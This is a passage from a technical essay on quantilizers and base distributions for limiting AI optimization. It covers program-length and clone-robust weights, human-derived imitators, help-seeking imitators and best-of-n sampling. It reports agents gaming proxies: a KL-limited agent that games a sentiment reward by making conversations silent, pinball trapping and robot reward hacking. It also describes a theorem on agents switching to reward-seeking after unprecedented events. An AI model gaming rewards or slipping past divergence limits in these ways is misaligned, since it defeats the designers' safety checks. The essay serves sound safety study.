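With these weights, a quantilizer with q = 2⁻ⁿ scores about as well on any goal as an optimizer that always takes the best strategy it can specify in n bits, give or take a fixed number of bits. A q of one in a million corresponds to about 20 bits.

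The best strategy that an n-bit program can specify has a base probability of at least 2⁻ⁿ. The strategies that score at least as well therefore have a total base probability of at least 2⁻ⁿ and fill the whole top quantile, so every choice the quantilizer makes is at least as good as the optimizer's.

The other half uses a long numbered series of strategies drawn from γ by a pseudo-random generator, a short program that produces the same random-looking sequence every time. About one draw in 2ⁿ belongs to the top 2⁻ⁿ of the base distribution. With n = 20, the first five million or so draws have a more than 99% chance of including at least one such strategy. The optimizer can specify that strategy with 23 bits for its number in the series, plus a fixed number of bits for the generator. The optimizer then does roughly as well as the quantilizer, unless a few very rare strategies account for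 most of the quantilizer's average.

The equivalence requires a language that can express an instruction such as "run this generator and carry out draw number 3,141,592", and a base distribution that gives an n-bit strategy a probability of around 2⁻ⁿ. Some people would extend the equivalence to random physical movements, arguing that a robot could walk to a computer and type in the program. This seems doubtful, because the chance of typing an 8-bit character correctly by random movement is far below 1 in 256. The difference would grow with every character instead of staying a fixed number of bits.

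The result can be read as an argument against quantilizers in general. Many researchers consider limiting an AI system's output an inadequate safety measure, so if quantilization amounts to the same thing, it should be inadequate too. This argument is largely right for length-weighted base distributions, and it applies to the guarantee as well as the score. The output-limited optimizer always takes a strategy with a base probability of at least 2⁻ⁿ, so its density ratio is at most 2ⁿ, the same limit as the quantilizer's. Neither bound limits the risk if an n-bit program can cause the catastrophe.

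There is also reason to fear that dangerous programs are short. A program that searches for the highest-scoring plan and carries it out doesn't have to spell out the plan. It needs only the goal and the search procedure, and may be much shorter than a program that does the job in an ordinary, careful way. Length weighting would then favour the very maximizers that designers wanted to avoid. (Learned imitators may have a preference for simple programs too, but there it competes with data about what people do.)

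The argument is much less damaging to a quantilizer whose base distribution comes from human behaviour. Suppose people steer a coffee-making robot with a joystick and succeed half the time. A quantilizer with q = 0.25 that samples from a good model of their attempts is roughly an optimizer with two bits of output, enough to choose one of four human attempts. Even with 20 bits, it can only choose from about a million things a person might have done with the joystick, whereas 20 bits of a free programming language might specify a program that no person would ever write.

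### Weights that ignore clones

Another way to handle the red and blue buses is to keep the list of options but make similar ones share their weight. A clone is an option that matches another in everything that matters. In voting theory, the economist Nicolaus Tideman counted a group of candidates as clones if no voter ranks any other candidate between them. He proposed that adding a clone should never change whether the winner comes from that group.

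Some well-known voting rules fail this test. In the Borda count, a candidate gets one point each time a voter ranks another candidate below it. If three of five voters prefer A to B and the other two prefer B to A, A wins by 3 points to 2. Suppose we add a clone of B, which every voter ranks just below B. A then gets 6 points, B gets 7 and the clone gets 2, so B wins even though no voter has changed their ranking of A and B.

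*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) finds the same flaw in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train language models. People compare pairs of answers, and an algorithm uses their choices to assign each answer a reward. A common version of this algorithm is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count, so duplicate answers can change the rewards. According to the paper, a simple preprocessing step can deal with exact duplicates, but this is a weak guarantee because two generated answers are rarely identical. Approximate clones, such as two answers that differ only in a synonym for one adjective, are a more realistic concern.

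Exact duplicates are also easy to handle in a base distribution. If the designer recognizes the 100 variants of the catastrophe as one option and divides a single weight among them, γ(B) is 0.001 again and the bound returns to 1%. But merging all options within some fixed distance doesn't work for approximate clones, because an option just inside the limit would get a very different weight from one just outside.

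Berriaud (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, proposes a general solution for sets in which every pair of elements has a distance. The weights must follow the same rule for all elements (symmetry), must not jump when an element moves slightly (continuity), and must be partly shared among clones. Berriaud also gives a general method for constructing such weights in Euclidean space. The intended uses include benchmarks with many overlapping tasks and questionnaires that match voters with parties.

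A simple rule shows how weights can change smoothly with similarity. Give each pair of options a similarity between 0 for completely different and 1 for identical. Then choose the weights so that, for every option, the weights of all the options (itself included), each multiplied by its similarity to that option, add up to 1. Finally, rescale the weights to total 1. With a car and two identical buses, the buses together get half the weight, as common sense suggests. If the buses have nothing in common, they get two thirds, as Luce's rule predicts. If their similarity is 0.5, they get 57%. (The rule can give a negative weight to an option that has many others close around it, so it needs an adjustment in such cases. Tom Leinster and Emily Roff have used related ideas to define a uniform distribution on a metric space.)

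The table shows the results of applying this rule to the list of 999 harmless options and 100 variants of the catastrophe, again with q = 0.1. Each harmless option has a similarity of 0 to every other option.

| Similarity between variants | Total weight of the variants, relative to one harmless option | Bound on P(B) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1% |
| 0.9 | 1.11 | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.0% |
| 0.1 | 9.17 | 9.1% |
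| 0 | 100 | 91% |

If the similarity between variants is s, their total weight is at most 1/s times that of one harmless option, however many variants there are. This improves on equal weights, where enough variants always make the bound too loose to guarantee anything.

But the designer has to decide what counts as similar. Suppose a list consists of 10,000 payment emails that differ only slightly in wording and address, and one of them goes to a fraudster whose address differs from a supplier's by a single letter. If the designer measures similarity by text, all the emails are near-clones with almost equal weights, so γ(B) is about 0.0001 and the bound is about 0.1%. If she measures it by consequences, the 9,999 harmless emails are clones that share one weight, while the fraudulent one has a weight to itself. γ(B) is then 0.5 and the bound exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

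The measure based on consequences produces the worse base distribution, even though it arguably better reflects what matters to the company. Clone-robust weights are designed to give dissimilar things fair weight, which makes sense when someone is combining test scores or political questions. But a low γ(B) requires a distribution that stays close to ordinary behaviour and gives a bizarre action very little weight, however different it is from everything else on the list.

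## Base distributions taken from human behaviour

Suppose the flywheel's operators run it above 90% of its top speed in one minute out of 100,000. An engineer who described those as the minutes above 81% of the maximum energy would count the same minutes and get the same frequency. Splitting the readings more finely or sorting the operators' actions under new headings wouldn't change the frequency either. This is the main argument for taking γ from what people do. How often an event happens is a fact about the world, whereas equal weights depend on somebody's list of actions and program lengths depend on the programming language.

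There is also some reason to expect catastrophes to be rare. A company that has been in business for twenty years has evidence that its staff rarely do anything ruinous, although this evidence is subject to survivorship bias because companies ruined by their staff have closed.

### Whose behaviour, and under what conditions

Every frequency is relative to a reference class, meaning some group of people in some range of situations. The table gives invented figures for three reference classes at one plant. The last column shows how many catastrophe-free decisions an engineer would need on record to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the frequency is no higher than stated.

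| Reference class | Frequency of catastrophe | Bound on P(B) with q = 0.01 | Decisions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All operators | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻³ | 300,000 |
| Certified operators | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁵ | 30 million |
| Operators under time pressure | 10⁻³ | 0.1 | 3,000 |

Each bound is correct for a quantilizer that samples from the behaviour in its row. A designer who imitates only certified operators gets a safer agent as well as a lower bound. But it is a mistake to take the frequency from one row and the agent from another. For example, if engineers train the agent on everyone's records because there are more of them, but calculate the bound from the certified operators' frequency, the bound is too low by a factor of 100.

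A designer can also draw the wrong conclusion from the figures about what certification does. Suppose certified operators never work under time pressure, and every operator, certified or not, causes a catastrophe once in a thousand decisions under pressure and once in ten million otherwise. If 1% of all decisions happen under pressure, the overall frequency is 0.01 × 10⁻³ + 0.99 × 10⁻⁷, or about 10⁻⁵, and all three rows come out as in the table, even though certification has no effect. An agent trained on the certified operators' records has no examples of work under pressure, so if the plant uses it mainly in emergencies, the bound of 10⁻⁵ is irrelevant.

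The logician John Venn discussed this problem in 1866. Any event belongs to many classes, and its frequency can be different in each. Hans Reichenbach later advised using the narrowest class for which one can compile reliable statistics. That is sensible for life insurance, but for rare catastrophes, narrowing the class even slightly can leave too little data. Estimating the rate for certified operators already takes 30 million recorded decisions, and no plant will ever have that many from certified operators on a night shift in a heatwave.

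Some situations have no reference class. No clerk has ever been able to approve 10,000 payments in a second, so there is no data on how often clerks would misuse that power. If the correspondence program can approve payments that fast, the designer has to guess what clerks would do or use a model to estimate it.

### A predictor that knows too much

The narrowest class is one person at one moment, and it contains only one action. This leads to an objection to learning γ from people. A very good model of a clerk would predict that she will almost certainly send a refund, so a quantilizer sampling from this prediction would have almost no other actions to choose from. A worse model would spread its probability over more actions, but the spread would reflect the model's ignorance more than the clerk's behaviour. She could help by deliberately acting at random, but it isn't clear how she should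 do this.

One reply is that most of the plans people don't carry out never occurred to them, so few were considered and rejected. A designer could therefore vary the person's starting state and collect the actions the model predicts for each version. The model could predict her choice from a list with the options in different orders, or her behaviour if the room were slightly warmer or if she had just thought of some random words. These variations can make decisions worse, since someone in an artificially warm room is a poor judge of whether to take a jacket. On this view, most cases would still be fine, and designers could choose different variations for different kinds of task.

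That seems right for many everyday tasks, but the choice of variations also affects γ(B). Suppose a clerk would send a password to an outsider if and only if she were exhausted. If the designer makes her exhausted in one simulation out of a thousand, γ(B) is 0.001. If the designer makes her exhausted in one out of ten, it is 0.1. The safest choice is to make simulated clerks exhausted as often as real ones are, which amounts to choosing a reference class.

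The objection is also more about usefulness than safety. In the plant example, one decision in 100,000 is catastrophic. If q is 0.01, a predictor that uses no information about the particular moment gives B a probability of 10⁻⁵ every time, so the bound is 10⁻³. A perfect predictor gives B a probability of 1 just before an operator causes a catastrophe and 0 at all other times. The quantilizer then copies the operator exactly, and the average risk is only 10⁻⁵. With a predictor that detects only time pressure, the bound is 0.1 for the 1% of decisions made under pressure and 10⁻⁵ for the others. This averages about 10⁻³, the same as for the first predictor, but nearly all of the risk is in the pressured decisions, where a supervisor could look for it.

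### The bound applies to the imitator

If a designer trains an imitator on records of human behaviour and samples from it, the imitator is the base distribution, and γ(B) in the bound is the probability that the imitator assigns to B. The bound doesn't include h(B), the frequency with which people cause B.

One might hope that good training makes the two nearly equal. Engineers usually train an imitator to make its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from people small:

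KL(h‖γ) = the average, over the actions people take, of log(h(a)/γ(a))

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The average is over actions people take, so the probability that the imitator assigns to other actions matters only because it leaves slightly less for the ones people do take.

Suppose people never do B, and an otherwise perfect imitator gives it a probability of 0.001. All the other probabilities are then 0.1% too low, and the divergence is log(1/0.999), or about 0.001 nats. This is an excellent model by the usual standards. But if B has the highest proxy utility, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 chooses B every time.

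Detecting such an error takes many records of human behaviour. A thousand records, none containing B, are only about 2.7 times as likely under the perfect model as under the flawed one. To keep P(B) below one in a million at this q, the imitator's probability for B must be below 10⁻⁹, and distinguishing a probability that small from zero would take billions of records.

An imitator can't simply give a probability of zero to everything missing from its records, or it would rule out whatever people happen not to have done yet. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) uses a standard remedy for problems with finitely many states and actions, which is to add one imaginary observation of each action:

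γ(a in state s) = (N(s, a) + 1) / (N(s) + A)

Here N(s) is the number of times the demonstrators were in state s, N(s, a) is the number of times they took action a there, and A is the number of actions on the list.

This formula's result depends on how the list divides up the actions. Suppose demonstrators were in some state 990 times, the list has ten actions, and nobody ever took the catastrophic one. The imitator gives that action a probability of 1/1,000, and with q = 0.1 the bound is 1%. If the designer splits the catastrophe into 100 variants, their combined probability is 100/1,099, and the bound is 91%. These are the same figures as for the list of 1,000 equally weighted options, although this γ comes from human data. More data greatly reduces both probabilities, to about 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴ after a million visits. But the second is still about a hundred times the first, because the records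 show only that nobody took these actions, so the formula gives each variant as much probability as it would give the undivided catastrophe.

*Demonstration-Regularized RL* also proves that the divergence from the demonstrator to this imitator falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. This is a good result for imitation, but the divergence it limits, KL(h‖γ), can be small even when γ(B) is dangerously large.

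### Nine runs, thirty-eight and four

Carey's experiments used base distributions learned from people playing three games. The table gives the details and the number of runs in the top 1%.

| Task | Recorded runs | Demonstrators | Proxy utility | True reward | Top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car between two hills | 901 | The experimenter | Distance to the right | Reaching the goal quickly | 9 |
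| One-legged hopping | 3,835 | Carey and a student | Average forward lean | Time survived plus distance | 38 |
| Video pinball | 380 | Players in a public dataset | Game score | Score minus a penalty for trapping the ball | 4 |

(The separate totals for Carey and the student add up to 3,735, so the paper has a slip somewhere.)

The agents that maximized the proxy all found ways to exploit it. The car stayed on the right-hand hill without going to the finish, the hopper leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it scored points indefinitely. The hopping quantilizer with q = 0.01 was the only quantilizer that clearly beat plain imitation. Larger values of q improved hopping only slightly.

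In theory, pinball should have suited quantilizers best. Its proxy omits only a harm, so Taylor's guarantee applies, while the proxies in the other two games can also omit benefits. Carey points out that the results don't match the theory. The most likely explanation is that the pinball agents never approximated quantilizers well. In the other games, the agents scored higher on the proxy as q fell, as quantilizers should, but pinball showed no clear trend. At q = 0.01, the pinball network learned from about four games, while the hopping network had ten times as many runs. In the human hopping runs, leaning forward also tended to accompany better hopping, so the runs with the highest proxy scores were good runs.

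The experiments can't test the bound for rare events, because 380 runs would most likely contain no example of something that people do once in 10,000 times. The reference classes are also very small, and in one game the human behaviour comes from a single experimenter playing at a keyboard.

### Behaviour after an unprecedented event

A much larger set of records would solve many of these problems, but perhaps not the worst one. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that maximize reward while staying close to an imitator. The limit is on KL(agent‖imitator), the log of the density ratio averaged over the agent's own actions. Developers commonly train language models with a penalty of this kind. A quantilizer meets such a limit automatically. Its density ratio never exceeds 1/q, so its divergence is at most log(1/q), or 6.9 nats for q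 = 0.001.

Keeping the agent close to the imitator doesn't guarantee that it is close to the people, even if the imitator is close to them. Cohen and colleagues prove this for the KL divergence, which, unlike ordinary distances, doesn't obey the triangle inequality, the rule that the direct route between two places is never longer than a detour. For example, suppose the people never do B, the imitator does it with probability 0.001, and the agent copies the imitator exactly. The divergence from people to imitator is 0.001 nats and that from agent to imitator is zero, but the divergence from agent to people is infinite because the agent sometimes does what people never do.

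Their main theorem is about an ideal imitator with unlimited computing power, which considers every program that could predict the demonstrator's next action. Each program starts with a weight that halves with every extra bit of length, and gains weight when its predictions turn out right. The imitator's prediction is the weighted average of the programs' predictions.

Now suppose an event E happens for the first time. It can be anything that a program can recognize, such as the first email to a new country. Choose any target v below the highest value that an agent could achieve from then on. The theorem says that some policy achieves more than v with a divergence from the imitator, in bits, of less than

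Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v × p) + d

K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something, here the utility function and the test for whether E has happened. The third term supplies the number that sets when the search for a good policy stops, and p is the probability that the ideal predictor gives to the history so far. The last term, d, is a constant for the code that runs the search and switches between behaviours. The sum does not depend on how safely the demonstrators behaved.

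The proof pairs each program in the mixture with a second one that makes the same predictions until E happens and then predicts reward-seeking behaviour. The second program is at most Δ bits longer, so its starting weight is at least 2^−Δ times that of the first. Because their predictions are identical until E happens, the records up to then don't change the ratio of their weights. When E happens, therefore, programs with at least 2^−Δ of the total weight predict that the demonstrator will start seeking reward regardless of the consequences.

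The proof also applies to quantilizers. If the reward-seeking behaviour leads to catastrophe, the imitator's γ(B) is at least 2^−Δ, so the bound guarantees nothing when q is 2^−Δ or smaller. For Δ = 20, that threshold is about one in a million.

More data of the ordinary kind would barely help. As the records grow, the remaining unprecedented events become harder to describe, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest one grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. After a trillion steps, "step 10¹³" is still a short description of something that hasn't happened. The agent can also imitate people until a suitable event occurs, then use its whole divergence allowance. Developers of self-driving cars face a practical version of this problem, since unfamiliar road conditions keep turning up even after they have collected enormous datasets.

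How worrying this is depends on the size of Δ. Cohen and colleagues call the constant d small, but 20 bits is very little code. If the search and the switch took 100 characters of 8 bits each, Δ would be at least 800, and 2^−800 is about 10⁻²⁴¹, far below any q a designer would use. But people plan and pursue rewards, so a program that predicts them well may already contain a search procedure that the altered version could reuse. The extra length might then be much smaller, and nobody knows how to measure it for a trained neural network.

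This also brings back the dependence on description that human data were meant to remove. For ordinary decisions, the records outweigh the starting weights, so the choice of programming language hardly matters. In an unprecedented situation, "acts like a clerk" and "acts like a clerk until E, then seeks reward" fit the records equally well, and the first gets more weight only because its program is shorter. γ(B) would therefore be larger in a language with a short command for the switch than in one without it.

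The philosopher Nelson Goodman made a similar point in 1955 with the invented word "grue", which applies to things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" seems a simpler hypothesis than "all emeralds are grue" only because English has a short word for green.

### Silence from a language model

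Cohen and colleagues then looked for the effect in a real system. They simulated a conversation between a teacher and a student using Mixtral, a language model they describe as nearly state of the art. The agent wrote the teacher's lines and received a reward between 0 and 1 for how positive each student reply was, as measured by a separate automatic sentiment scorer. The base version of Mixtral wrote the student's lines and also served as the imitator that limited the agent. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

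The agent had a fixed allowance of KL divergence for each episode, either 10 or 20 nats, which its design prevented it from exceeding. A quantilizer over whole conversations with a clean cut-off would have a divergence of 10 nats at q ≈ 1/22,000 and 20 nats at q ≈ 1/485,000,000. The researchers did three training runs with 20 nats and four with 10, but discarded one of the 10-nat runs because the agent had learned too little.

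With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and empty turns are so short that many of them fit into an episode. The agent used much of its allowance on the first few silences. Later silences used little, because Mixtral predicts that a teacher who has been silent several times will stay silent. The agent also switched from double to single spacing, which made room for even more turns. With 10 nats, it couldn't make the conversation completely silent, but it used almost all of its allowance trying, with moderate success.

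GPT-3.5 Turbo, another language model, compared pairs of transcripts and picked the better one and the more complex one.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 20 nats | Base model, 88.7% | Base model, 96.0% |
| Base model against 10 nats | Base model, 84.7% | Base model, 71.0% |
| 10 nats against 20 nats | 10 nats, 82.3% | 10 nats, 85.7% |

Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent is more than 10 nats away from the people whose writing Mixtral imitates, even when it is within 10 nats of Mixtral. In longer conversations with the same allowance, empty replies were about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20, because more of each conversation came after the switch. Cohen and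 colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence of a conversation rather than the divergence per token.

The experiment supports only part of the theory. Silence is a simple behaviour, and the agent did exploit the imitator's tendency to continue simple patterns. But the theorem concerns behaviour that is simple because it earns reward, which isn't why silence is simple, and nothing in the experiment resembled an agent searching for ways to seize control. The experiment also used a single artificial task with a rather weak judge, and it didn't test a quantilizer. A quantilizer would have chosen silence only if mostly silent conversations scored highest and the base model produced them often enough to make up a good part of the top quantile. Still, the behaviour appeared at a level of optimization well within the range a designer might consider, and it isn't clear that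 the reward-seeking programs in the proof would.

A different measure of closeness wouldn't necessarily be safer. Cohen and colleagues also examine a limit on total variation distance, the largest change in the probability of any event. Under such a limit, only the actions that maximize the flawed reward become more likely, even if the imitator is perfect.

### An imitator that asks for help

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose changing the imitator to the design in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). This imitator acts only as far as all the plausible models of the demonstrator agree, and otherwise asks the demonstrator what to do.

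At each step, the imitator ranks its models of the demonstrator by their current weight. It keeps a model if the model's weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any of the kept models assigns to it. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks for help.

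Suppose three models of how a clerk deals with a complaint have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and α is 0.2. The second model stays because 0.3 is more than 0.2 × 0.9, but the third is dropped because 0.1 is less than 0.2 × 1.

| Action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Weighted average | Help-seeking imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give a refund | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.61 | 0.5 |
| Write an explanation | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.34 | 0.3 |
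| Delete the records | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Ask the clerk | – | – | – | – | 0.2 |

If Model 1 is correct, the clerk never deletes records, but the ordinary weighted average gives deletion a probability of 0.05. A quantilizer with q = 0.05 could delete records every time if it used this average as its base distribution, but would never delete them if it used the help-seeking imitator.

As long as the true model is among those the imitator keeps, the lowest probability that any of them gives an action can't be higher than the true one, so γ(a) ≤ h(a). A quantilizer that samples from this imitator takes action a with probability at most γ(a)/q, and therefore at most h(a)/q, so the bound is again in terms of the people's own behaviour. If the imitator's probabilities add up to less than q, the agent has to ask for help with the remainder, which adds at most the person's own rate of catastrophe.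 Cohen, Bengio and colleagues prove the corresponding result for agents with a limit on KL divergence.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda demonstrate the imitator with an imaginary travel agent who chooses restaurants for three clients. Each recommendation has four features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star, and each client wants each feature one third of the time, two thirds of the time or always. This gives 3¹², or about half a million, possible models of the agent. A client leaves for good once the recommendations are clearly wrong for them. Over 20 simulations of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked for help 487 times on average, and no client ever left. Clients needed a recommendation in three eighths of the steps, so the imitator handled about 96% of requests alone.

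The proofs cover work that never restarts, which suits the travel agency because nobody can reset a relationship with an offended client. They also show that the imitator asks less and less often, in the sense that the cubes of its probabilities of asking have a finite sum over all time. It could still ask many questions, since a probability of 1/t^0.4 at step t would satisfy the theorem and lead to about 6,600 requests in the first million steps.

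Imitating real people is difficult because α may have to be extremely small. To keep the true model for ever with probability at least 1 − δ, α must be smaller than δ times the true model's starting weight. With half a million equally weighted models, an α of 10⁻¹⁴ is easily small enough. But if the shortest program that predicts a clerk has a million bits, its weight is 2^−1,000,000, and α must be smaller still. The imitator would then have to keep a huge number of models, and it might ask about nearly everything for a very long time. The weights also depend on the programming language, and Cohen, Hutter and Nanda concede that "there are no clear desiderata when choosing a language". If α is small enough, a bad choice of language is at least noticeable, because the imitator asks too many questions.

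Nobody can run the exact method on realistic problems. A developer could instead train several imitators and take the lowest probability any of them gives, which Cohen, Bengio and colleagues consider a possible step in the right direction. They are reluctant to recommend it where catastrophes are possible, unless there is a strong argument that the imitators cover every plausible model. Imitators with the same architecture, trained on the same records, could easily make the same mistake and all give B too high a probability without triggering a question.

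Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, do without weights on programs. They study an agent that can consult a mentor and aims to avoid catastrophe over its whole lifetime. They prove that without further restrictions, any agent that consults its mentor in a share of cases that shrinks to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. They also give an algorithm for mentors whose behaviour belongs to a class of rules simple enough to learn in the usual mathematical sense. Its rate of questions and its extra risk compared with the mentor both fall to zero over time.

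In place of a prior, Plaut and colleagues assume that what is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. If the agent does in situation x what the mentor would do in situation x′, the chance of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most a fixed number L times the distance between x and x′. A suitable L and measure of distance must exist, but the agent doesn't need to know them. If distance is measured by text, the payment emails to a supplier and to the fraudster with a nearly identical address are again very close, so L has to be enormous, and a long-run assurance may then take a very long time to become useful. If the description of each email includes whether the address matches the supplier's file, the two are far apart, and a modest L is enough.

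## Base distributions taken from a pretrained language model

Few companies have enough records of their own clerks to train an imitator from scratch. A designer can instead use a pretrained language model, which was trained only to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text, much of it written in the course of ordinary work. If she gives it a customer's complaint and the words "The clerk decided to", it will produce as many plans as she likes. The model's distribution over continuations of this prompt serves as γ. She can score the plans by the proxy utility U and have the agent carry out one of the best.

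In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Jermyn describes sampling from a suitably conditioned model as a natural way to build a quantilizer, but doubts that this adds much safety. However, plain sampling is already the most cautious form of quantilizing, and its safety should be compared with a maximizer's. A comment on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, describes training a quantilizer as an open problem, but sampling from a pretrained model needs no further training.

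### Drawing n plans and taking the best

The simplest version, best-of-n sampling, draws n complete plans and carries out the one with the highest score. As with the best of several programs inside a coarse action, no event becomes more than n times as likely, because the output is always one of the n draws:

P(B) ≤ min(1, n × γ(B))

With n = 100 and γ(B) = 10⁻⁶, the probability of catastrophe is at most 10⁻⁴, the same limit as for a quantilizer with q = 0.01. This bound doesn't depend on the scores, so it holds for any rule for picking one of the n draws, even one that always picks the worst.

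A plan's percentile u is the fraction of γ that scores no higher. The best of n draws has a percentile of at most u only if all n draws do, which has probability uⁿ. The density ratio at u is therefore n × uⁿ⁻¹, as *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?* (2026) derives. This ratio is n at the top percentile and decreases below it, whereas a quantilizer's ratio is 1/q throughout the top fraction q and zero elsewhere.

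For separate plans, *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) gives the probability of choosing plan y as F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ, where F(y) is the chance that a draw scores no higher than y and F⁻(y) is the chance that it scores lower. In the stock-trading example with n = 5, the agent starts the rumour with probability 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. The quantilizer with q = 0.2 has the same limit and starts the rumour 10% of the time. Its average proxy utility is 12.1, compared with 11.2 for best-of-5, as expected from Taylor's optimality theorem.

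Best-of-n differs more from a quantilizer in some respects when n is large. Best-of-100 chooses a plan outside the top 1% in 37% of cases. It also stays closer to γ on average than a quantilizer with q = 0.01 and a clean cut-off, which has a KL divergence of 4.6 nats. According to *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024), the divergence for best-of-n is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 3.6 nats for n = 100.

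A designer can get closer to a true quantilizer by drawing N plans and picking at random among the best k. A batch contains N × γ(B) catastrophic plans on average. Even if all of them reach the top k, the chance of picking one is their number divided by k, so

P(B) ≤ (N/k) × γ(B)

With N = 1,000 and k = 100, the factor is 10, the same as for a quantilizer with q = 0.1, so sampling error doesn't loosen the bound.

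She could instead fix a passing score in advance and draw plans until one exceeds it. *BOND* (2024) estimates a text's percentile by sampling other texts from the base model and counting how many score no higher, and reports that a limited number of samples works well. But errors in the passing score affect the safety bound. If she uses the score of the tenth best of 1,000 plans, the fraction of γ above it will rarely be exactly 1%, and the limit on the density ratio will average 1,000/9, or about 111, instead of 100.

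Best-of-n and top-k selection don't require a list of possible plans, their probabilities or a measure of similarity between them. If someone renames an action or splits it into ten, the model still produces the same texts with the same frequencies. This is an advantage over weighting actions equally, but it applies only to the sampling, and the designer can still lose it through what she does before or after.

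### Why more samples can give worse answers

Engineers widely use best-of-n with a learned scorer, called a reward model, as the proxy. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) examines when this works. It assumes that the mean squared error between the scores and the true rewards is ε² over the base model's answers. Best-of-n makes no answer more than n times as likely, so the mean squared error over the chosen answers is at most n × ε², and the average error is at most √(n × ε²). This is Taylor's argument with squared error in place of cost. If ε is 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, the average error can reach 0.1 with n = 100 and 1 with n = 10,000.

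Too few samples also cause a loss, because they may not include a good answer. Huang and colleagues measure this risk with coverage, which is how many times more likely a good policy is than the base model to give an answer, averaged over the good policy's answers. If the good policy always gives one answer that the base model produces once in a thousand draws, coverage is 1,000. Apart from constants and a logarithm, the total loss is at most coverage/n + √(n × ε²). The first term falls as n grows and the second rises, and Huang and colleagues prove that the loss does grow with n in bad cases.

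In their tests on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy first rose with n and then fell. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the same pattern. These falls are consistent with the bound, because wrong answers are common under the base model. As n grows, n × γ(wrong answer) soon exceeds 1, and the bound no longer limits how often wrong answers occur. The bound is useful only for events much rarer than one in n.

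Huang and colleagues propose an alternative that gives an answer more weight the further its score exceeds a threshold, and no weight if it scores below. A separate setting, β, limits the density ratio to roughly the maximum possible reward divided by β, however many samples the program draws. Choosing at random from the top k of N samples also gives a limit that doesn't grow with N, provided k/N stays fixed. A designer can then use more computation to rank plans more finely without making a catastrophe more likely.

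*From Curiosity to Caution* considers that method too conservative and instead lowers the score of answers that look unlike typical ones. In its GSM8K test, accuracy kept improving as n increased. The penalty might lower the score of a plan nobody would ordinarily write, but it may not affect a fraudulent payment email, which can look entirely typical.

Choosing randomly among the better candidates is a milder remedy. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested this on robot-control models, with 75 candidates per choice. Without selection, the robot completed its task safely 43.8% of the time and broke a safety rule 10.3% of the time. Moderately soft selection raised safe completion by about 8 or 9 percentage points, but very soft selection lost most of that gain. No single setting was best on both measures under every type of scoring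 error. The safety bound is no use here because 75 times the 10.3% violation rate is more than 100%, so the improvement had to come from the scores.

### One plan in thousands of wordings

The model assigns probabilities to strings of tokens, but the same catastrophic plan can be worded in many ways. Either "Send him the passwords" or "Forward the login details to this address" could ruin a company. γ(B) is therefore the sum of the probabilities of every wording of every catastrophic plan. If a plan has 10,000 wordings with a probability of 10⁻⁹ each, its total probability is 10⁻⁵, so counting only one wording would underestimate it by a factor of 10,000.

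Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, describe this problem in multiple-choice tests. If the right answer is "computer", the model may give part of the probability to "PC", which is not among the choices, and a wrong answer can then get more probability than "computer". *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) points out that this can't happen if all the unlisted strings together have less probability than the gap between the top two choices.

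By similar reasoning, a designer could find an upper bound on γ(B) by adding up the probabilities of all the strings she knows to be harmless and subtracting the total from 1. This is feasible for an agent that chooses among a few dozen fixed commands, but not for one that writes plans in free text, because almost all the probability then belongs to strings that nobody has ever written out.

The probability of each wording is also a sum, because a model can build the same text from different sequences of tokens. Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues (2024), in *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters*, count 78 ways to divide "Hello, world" into the tokens of GPT-2, an early language model. Nearly all the probability goes to the standard division, the one used in the training data. Their algorithm approximates the full sum, and on four newer models it gave a test text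 a clearly higher probability than the standard division alone did.

One can also forbid nonstandard divisions of text into tokens. In *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*, Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025) discard them and divide the remaining probabilities by Z, the chance that the model produces a standard division. If Z is 0.98, no event becomes more than about 2% more likely. The same arithmetic applies to any filter that rejects a sample and draws again. If a program accepts only correctly formatted commands and 5% of samples pass, a catastrophic command can become up to 20 times as likely.

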